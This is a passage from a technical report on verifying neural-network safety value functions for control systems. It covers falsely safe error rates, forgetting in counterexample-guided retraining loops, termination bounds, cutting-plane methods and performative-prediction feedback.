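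Training DeepReach as usual and raising the threshold for a safe label might give the same protection. To test this, Givens and colleagues adjusted each network's threshold until it labelled at most 1% of unsafe states safe, then compared the volumes of the predicted unsafe sets. In three dimensions, ConDR's set filled 8.82% of the space and DeepReach's 9.00%. In six dimensions the figures were 7.63% and 7.60%, so ConDR had no advantage there. They conclude that ConDR's low error rate is not simply due to labelling more states unsafe, but only the three-dimensional result supports this. The test is also weak evidence about ConDR as trained, because in six dimensions it already labelled far fewer than 1% of unsafe states safe, and adjusting its threshold to match the target made it less cautious.

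ConDR's guarantee applies to the exact solution of its shifted equation, which lies below the true value by at most ε(T − t) and so has no falsely safe states. For the cart at v = −1 with one second left, that solution would place the boundary between 0.50 and 0.52. A trained network only approximates this solution. ConDR's learned value was at or below the true one at 96% of states in three dimensions and 99% in six. On all four test systems, 1% to 3% of sampled points violated q ≥ 0. Guaranteeing the correction would require bounding these violations at every point, which sampling cannot do.

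Some collisions also remained despite fewer wrong labels. In the six-dimensional game, 7.8% of runs from safe starting states still ended in a collision with the learned pursuer, compared with 9.8% for DeepReach. Few falsely safe states were left, so many of these collisions may happen because the learned controller turns the wrong way, which a cautious value does not correct.

ConDR loses under 1% of safe states in both games, while the verified network from the retraining loop loses 60% on the cart with a pole. But the tasks differ, and only the verified network has a proof that no predicted-safe state violates the one-step conditions, at least for the fitted dynamics. A retraining loop could start from a ConDR network, and it would then have fewer falsely safe states to remove.

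### Telling the cases apart

Several measurements together can show what a round of retraining did:

| Measurement | Old errors exposed | Forgetting | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of unsafe states labelled safe | Falls | Rises, or stops falling | Falls or stays at zero |
| Share of safe states labelled unsafe | Stays about the same | Can go either way | Rises |
| Old counterexamples, tested again | Stay corrected | Some are wrong again | Stay corrected |
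| Location of new counterexamples | Upstream of the old ones | At or near the old ones | Few or none anywhere |

The retest should check the label of a state known to be unsafe as well as the one-step condition. Suppose the loop resolved the conflict between B and C by wrongly raising C's value. When it later lowers that value again, B violates the one-step condition a second time, even though B was mislabeled throughout and the network has forgotten nothing about it. Entering states complicate the retest further because the extra loss term can, by design, raise the value of a state that retraining had corrected. Recording which loss term raised the value would distinguish this increase from forgetting.

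A different search method is needed because a network that trains against one search may learn to pass only that one, as happened repeatedly on the robot arm. Held-out test states guard against the same problem, but many are needed if errors are rare. In the six-dimensional aircraft game, Givens and colleagues used 395,678 test states, of which about 29,000 were unsafe. ConDR's falsely safe rate of 0.06% corresponds to about 17 of those unsafe states. With 10,000 test states, the expected number of such errors would have been below one. The bounds that Deglurkar and colleagues obtained with Pick-to-Learn are far too loose for error rates this small.

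Published studies report some of these measurements. Yang and colleagues use random states to estimate the share of safe states kept, and use the solver as a second search. They prove that the modelled system has no falsely safe states after retraining, but do not report how many there were before. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* reports the same measurements, with 100,000 test states and the spread between runs. Givens and colleagues report both types of error, but compare training methods and do not follow one network through repeated repairs. Feng and colleagues report the verified volume, which combines both types of error in one number, with and without their fine-tuning stage.

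None of these studies reports how often a network's value at a corrected counterexample becomes wrong again. Yang and colleagues suggest that catastrophic forgetting may cause a loop to fail, but they do not measure it. The term comes from work on networks that learn one task after another. *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues, 2013) studied how training on a second task worsens a network's performance on the first.

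Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, looked for a similar effect within a single task. They counted a forgetting event each time a network misclassified a training example it had previously classified correctly. Networks forgot some examples frequently and others never, and the frequently forgotten examples were largely the same across architectures. If counterexamples behave the same way, a small group of states could cause much of the repeated work in a refinement loop, and training could sample those states more often.

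Research on repairing image classifiers measures the side effects of a repair more directly. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022) evaluates a repair on the failures it should correct and on a benchmark set where accuracy should not fall. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports efficacy, the share of targeted errors that a repair corrects, and drawdown, the accuracy it loses elsewhere. On the image classifier SqueezeNet, its method always found a layer whose repair kept drawdown below 6%. A cautious form of fine-tuning had very low drawdown but corrected few of the errors. Reporting only efficacy or only drawdown would have been misleading, as a completed proof is when the network's safe set is empty.

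A refinement loop could count forgetting events with almost no extra computation. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, a filter already tests the stored states before each update and keeps only those that still violate a condition. Also recording each state's label at that point would show how often corrected states become wrong again, provided that new states do not overwrite old ones in the store.

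## When a refinement loop is guaranteed to stop

A refinement loop can stop without producing a correct or useful function. Any loop with an iteration limit stops eventually, and CARe's loop stopped when training could not reach the next tolerance. If a loop stops because an exhaustive solver finds no counterexample, the final function meets the stated condition, but it may still be useless, as with the robot arm network that passed with an empty predicted safe set. A guarantee therefore has to cover whether the loop stops, whether the final function is correct, and whether its safe set is large enough to use.

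In *Verification-Aided Learning of Neural Network Barrier Functions with Termination Guarantees*, Chen, Molu and Fazlyab (2024) point out that alternating between training and verification may never end, because nothing ensures that each new function is closer to a valid one than the last.

This can happen even when every repair succeeds. Take the one-parameter function for the cart again, V̂ = p − cv², where H must be at least −0.1 at every velocity between −2 and 0, which requires c to be at least 0.475. In the earlier example the solver returned v = −1 and then v = −2, and the loop stopped. But a solver may return any violation it finds. Suppose it returns −1, −1.5, −1.75, −1.875 and so on, halving the distance to −2 each time, and training raises c only as far as the latest counterexample requires. Then c goes from 0.45 to 0.467, 0.471 and 0.473, and approaches 0.475 without ever reaching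 it, so the solver always finds a new error even though no old one returns.

Requiring a small margin makes this loop stop. If training has to raise H to −0.08 at each counterexample, the first two corrections set c to 0.46 and 0.473. Violations then remain only at speeds above 1.875, and correcting any one of them raises c to at least 0.478, which is enough to stop the loop.

### How many counterexamples there can be

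With a margin and one more assumption, the number of counterexamples is finite in any number of dimensions. The bound below is this report's own calculation, although packing arguments of this kind are standard.

Let q(x) be a quantity that is zero or negative at every counterexample. For the invariance condition, q(x) = max{−V̂(x), V̂(f(x))} has this property. Suppose that two things hold for every network the loop sends to the solver:

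1. q is at least m at every counterexample found so far.
2. Between any two states, q changes by at most L times the distance between them.

If the solver returns a new counterexample x, then q(x) ≤ 0, while q(y) ≥ m at every earlier counterexample y. Hence

m ≤ q(y) − q(x) ≤ L‖y − x‖,

and x is at least m/L away from every earlier counterexample.

Only a limited number of such points fit into a bounded state space. Suppose the space is scaled to a d-dimensional unit cube, distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, and m/L = 0.1. We can split each axis into ten intervals of length 0.1 that exclude their right-hand ends, plus the endpoint 1. This gives 11ᵈ cells. Two points in the same cell are less than 0.1 apart, so each cell contains at most one counterexample.

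| State variables | Most counterexamples possible | Time at one solver call per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 121 | 2 minutes |
| 6 | 1.8 million | 20 days |
| 13 | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 1.1 million years |

If a search returns many counterexamples, the same bound applies to the number of rounds, because we can count just one counterexample from each round.

Real loops can need far fewer solver calls than the bound. On the robot arm, which has six state variables, the solver returned only 14 counterexamples, although the gradient search had already removed many others. A correction to a network usually affects a much wider region than the bound assumes. If each correction reached no further than m/L from its counterexample, the loop could need the full 11ᵈ.

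Forgetting breaks the first premise because, if an old counterexample fails again after retraining, the solver can return the same point, at distance zero from the earlier one, any number of times. One can enforce the premise by retesting all stored counterexamples and training until each passes by the margin m, but that training may never finish.

The second premise can fail if the network fits a growing set of counterexamples with steeper and steeper slopes, because m/L then shrinks from round to round. When the bound is on the residual, L also depends on the second derivatives of V̂, which are large wherever a smooth network approximates a kink.

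Neither premise protects the safe set. Setting V̂ to −m everywhere satisfies both and ends the loop immediately with no predicted-safe states.

### Whether the exponential growth is unavoidable

The covering bound is an upper limit, so it does not show that a loop needs exponentially many counterexamples. A lower limit of this form exists for a related task, estimating the set of states that a system can occupy at the end of the horizon. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study how many independent random simulations one needs to estimate this set to within a distance r everywhere.

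The bound is a worst case over a family of problems. Suppose trajectories neither spread apart nor converge, the corners of the starting set may be as sharp as a cube's, and r is one twentieth of the set's radius. With fewer than about 460 simulations in two dimensions, or 74 million in six, every estimation method has more than a 5% chance of missing the target accuracy on at least one problem in the family.

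The theorem does not limit a refinement loop because it covers methods that use only the endpoints of independent simulations. The paper explicitly excludes adaptive sampling and methods that use a model of the system. Gradient search is adaptive, and an exhaustive solver uses the model.

The paper also tests an adaptive method, modelled on Lew and Pavone's, on simulated robot arms. According to the fitted error curves, halving the error with four state variables takes about 8 times as many uniform samples but only 5 times as many adaptive ones. With eight state variables, the factors are 25 and 19. Adaptive sampling therefore helps, but the number of samples needed still rises steeply with dimension.

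### When each counterexample rules out part of the weight space

The number of counterexamples need not depend on the number of state variables at all. Suppose that

V̂(x) = c₁φ₁(x) + … + cᵣφᵣ(x),

where the features φ are fixed and training changes only the r weights c. This describes a network in which only the last layer is trainable. For suitable conditions, a counterexample then gives a linear inequality that the weights must satisfy. It rules out the current weights and everything on the same side of a plane through the space of weights.

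With one weight, this allows a bisection search. On the cart, if H must be within 0.1 of zero at every velocity between −2 and 0, then c must lie between 0.475 and 0.525. The search starts with the range from 0 to 3 and always tries the midpoint. A counterexample shows whether c is too high or too low, so it removes at least half of the range. In the worst case the candidates are 1.5, 0.75, 0.375, 0.5625, 0.46875 and 0.515625, and the last one passes. The search never needs more than six candidates, whichever counterexamples are found, because six cuts would leave a range narrower than the set of valid weights it has to contain. The loop that ran forever also used one weight, but it always moved to the edge of the range still allowed.

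Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2018), in *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, extend this to many weights. A control Lyapunov function is positive everywhere except at a target state, and at every other state some control makes it decrease. Each available control gives its own set of acceptable weights. The union of these sets may not be convex, in which case a single plane cannot describe it. They therefore use a demonstrator, such as a slow model predictive controller, to choose one control at each counterexample, and require the function to decrease under that control.

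The method takes the largest ellipsoid that fits among the remaining weights and tries its centre. Each counterexample reduces the volume of the largest ellipsoid to at most 8/9 of what it was. If all weights start between −Δ and Δ, and the loop gives up once the ellipsoid is smaller than a ball of radius δ, it takes at most

r · ln(Δ/δ) / ln(9/8)

rounds. In one example, a cart on a spring with a rotating weight, the function has ten weights. With Δ/δ = 1,000, the limit would be about 590 rounds. For a last layer with 32 units and a constant term, the size that Yang and colleagues use, it would be about 1,900. The number of state variables doesn't appear in the formula, though it still affects how long each solver call takes.

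If the loop stops without finding a valid function, then no weights stay valid for the demonstrator's controls under every change of size δ. A valid function could still exist if some changes of that size make it invalid, or if it needs controls that the demonstrator did not choose. A poor demonstrator can therefore make the loop fail, but cannot make it accept an invalid function.

Chen and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks. For a system under a fixed policy, and with positive values meaning safe, their barrier functions must satisfy three conditions:

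- V̂(x) < 0 in the failure set,
- V̂(x) ≥ 0 at every state in a chosen starting set,
- V̂(f(x)) ≥ γV̂(x) at every state, for a fixed γ ≥ 0.

Under the third condition, a nonnegative value never becomes negative. All three conditions are linear in the last layer's weights, but the invariance condition of Yang and colleagues is not. Suppose one function has the value 3 at a state and 1 at the next state, and another has −1 and −3. Both satisfy the invariance condition, the second because it labels the first state unsafe. Their average has the values 1 and −1, which violate the condition.

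The linear condition is stricter because it also applies at unsafe states. Suppose the cart's policy brakes and then keeps the cart still. At a standstill, the third condition requires γ ≤ 1 where the value is positive and γ ≥ 1 where it is negative. So γ must be 1, and the value may never fall anywhere. Chen and colleagues use a vector of functions instead of a single one, which keeps the problem convex and makes it easier to enlarge the set of candidates.

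One approach is to train the whole network as usual, then freeze every layer except the last and adjust that layer with a cutting-plane method. If the frozen features allow a valid function, this second stage finds one after finitely many counterexamples. Cutting-plane methods generally need the set of valid weights to contain a small ball, since otherwise the remaining search region can keep shrinking around that set without its centre ever landing inside. In experiments with two different solvers, the second stage significantly improved both the success rate and the running time.

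This guarantee does not hold when all layers are trained. Suppose two weights in different layers multiply each other and a counterexample adds the constraint w₁w₂ ≥ 1. The pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both satisfy it, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), does not. The allowed weights no longer form a convex set, so a counterexample is not guaranteed to remove any fixed share of those that remain. If the frozen features are inadequate, the earlier layers need more training, and the theorem does not limit how often that can happen.

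The same method could in principle work for reachability value functions. With a fixed policy, the requirements that V̂ ≤ l and that V̂ never decrease along a trajectory under any disturbance are also linear in the last layer's weights. If the choice of control were left open, the constraints would again involve the union of sets that the demonstrator avoids.

### When the network chooses its own samples

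Some methods use the current network to choose the training samples, so each update also changes the next samples. The performative prediction framework, named after *Performative Prediction* (2020), describes this kind of feedback. For example, a traffic forecast can change the traffic it predicts. Park and Tu use this framework to describe the training of STEER2REACH as repeated gradient descent, because the solver draws new samples after every training step.

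A model is stable if it has the lowest loss on the samples it generates, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives conditions under which complete retraining in every round converges to a unique stable model. The conditions are that the loss has a curvature of at least μ in the weights, its gradient changes at a rate of at most β, the samples move by at most s per unit change in the weights, and sβ/μ < 1.

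Suppose a model has one weight θ, every sample is at z = 1 + sθ, and the loss is (θ − z)²/2, so β and μ are both 1. Each retraining replaces θ with 1 + sθ. Starting from θ = 0, s = 0.5 gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75, converging to 2, while s = 2 gives 1, 3 and 7, and θ keeps growing.

A neural reachability solver does not meet these conditions. Its loss is not convex in the weights, and its samples can change abruptly as the weights change. The learned controller for the cart accelerates at 1 or −1 depending on the sign of ∂V̂/∂v. Where this derivative is close to zero, a tiny change in the weights can reverse the acceleration and put the cart on a different trajectory. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without convexity in the weights, but the proof still requires assumptions about how the samples depend on the model.

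If a small change in the model can make the sample distribution jump, there may be no stable model, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. Suppose a small network overestimates the value by 1 − θ in one region and by θ in another. The learned controller steers towards high values, so all the samples come from the region with the larger error. If θ starts below 0.5, complete retraining sets it to 1, the samples move to the other region, and the next round sets θ to 0. Drawing half of the points uniformly reduces the swing to between 0.25 and 0.75 but doesn't end it. Small gradient steps would keep θ close to 0.5, which may be one reason to prefer them to complete retraining.

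*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that reusing samples from earlier rounds can guarantee convergence on a wider class of problems than using only the latest samples. Keeping old counterexamples is similar, but the theorem's assumptions may not hold for a refinement loop.

A loop can also converge to a bad result. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can be the one with the highest loss on its own samples. This happens with the loss θ²/2 − zθ if every sample is z = 0.75θ. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ converges to zero. But a model's loss on its own samples is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero.

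An exact value function avoids this problem because it has zero residual at every sample, so it is a fixed point of training under any sampling rule. But a function that satisfies the equation only at the sampled states is also a fixed point.

For example, a vehicle at a fork in the road can achieve a margin of at best −0.1 by going left and 0.5 by going right, but the network wrongly gives the right-hand road a value of −0.3. The learned controller therefore goes left, and the network assigns −0.1 to the fork. The equation holds at the fork and all along the left-hand road, so the loss is zero there. If no sample lands on the right-hand road, training never corrects its value, and the network continues to classify the fork as unsafe when it is safe.

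STEER2REACH starts its trajectories at random states, which makes such gaps less likely. But every trajectory starts at time 0, so a state may be well sampled early in the horizon and never visited later. Mixing in uniformly sampled states and times would give every part of the domain some chance of correction.

Park and Tu also tried minimising the loss directly, including the effect of the weights on the samples. When the controls have simple upper and lower limits, that effect has zero gradient almost everywhere, so the method behaves like the ordinary one. Smoothing the controls gave nonzero gradients but made training unstable.

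### What can keep a loop running

The guarantees for counterexample loops also assume that the solver gives exact answers. Solanki and colleagues note that this is impossible for general nonlinear formulas, because no algorithm can decide all of them. dReal can therefore return spurious counterexamples, which are points that narrowly satisfy the condition. If the best function that training can reach satisfies the condition only narrowly, the solver may keep rejecting it. Training to a slightly stricter tolerance than the one the solver checks leaves a margin for these errors.

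The mixed-integer solver of Yang and colleagues has a similar problem with states where V̂(x) and V̂(f(x)) are both exactly zero. Numerical tolerances add other borderline cases. Yang and colleagues expect all these cases to be rare and say that shrinking the predicted safe set slightly will usually remove them.

For some policies, though, shrinking does not help unless it removes the whole boundary. Suppose again that the cart stays still once it has stopped. Any continuous V̂ that is positive at some standstill position and negative at another must be zero at a position in between. The cart remains in that state, so V̂ is zero at both the current and next states, and the solver returns it as a counterexample. The loop cannot pass this check while V̂ changes sign along the line v = 0. A policy that pushes a stationary cart away from the wall avoids the problem.

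The network may also be too small. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) compares three small architectures on three systems, with ten random initialisations each. The shallowest, a single linear layer, was not expressive enough for complex systems. The required network size depended more on the dynamics than on the number of state variables.

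A network that is too small sometimes still passes, but its safe set leaves out many safe states. For the cart at velocities between −2 and 0, the linear function V̂ = p + 2v satisfies the safety conditions under full braking. It rises at the rate v + 2, which is never negative, and it is positive only if p is positive. But with positions up to 4, it labels 40% of the safe states as unsafe. A larger network could follow the curved boundary more closely.

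Yang and colleagues' loop can fail even when a valid function with a nonempty safe set exists. Their four failure modes correspond to different gaps in the guarantees.

| Failure mode | Cause suggested by Yang and colleagues | Why a bound on the number of rounds may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Training cannot remove the counterexamples | Inefficient search or catastrophic forgetting | Old counterexamples do not stay corrected |
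| The search finds nothing, but the solver keeps finding counterexamples | A search that misses some errors | The bound may allow millions of solver calls |
| A solver call exceeds the time limit | Too many combinations for the solver to check | The bound counts calls, not the time each one takes |
| The predicted safe set becomes empty | Too many safe states lost in retraining | The loop stops, and the network passes |

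Their three techniques reduce these problems, but they expect the underlying difficulties to persist as the number of state variables grows.

Only the last failure produces a network that passes verification. Chen and colleagues rule it out by requiring a chosen set of starting states to keep safe labels. But if that set contains even one unsafe state, such as the cart at (0.49, −1), no valid function exists. A cutting-plane method with a minimum size for the remaining set of candidates would then stop and report failure, while ordinary retraining would continue until it reached its iteration limit.
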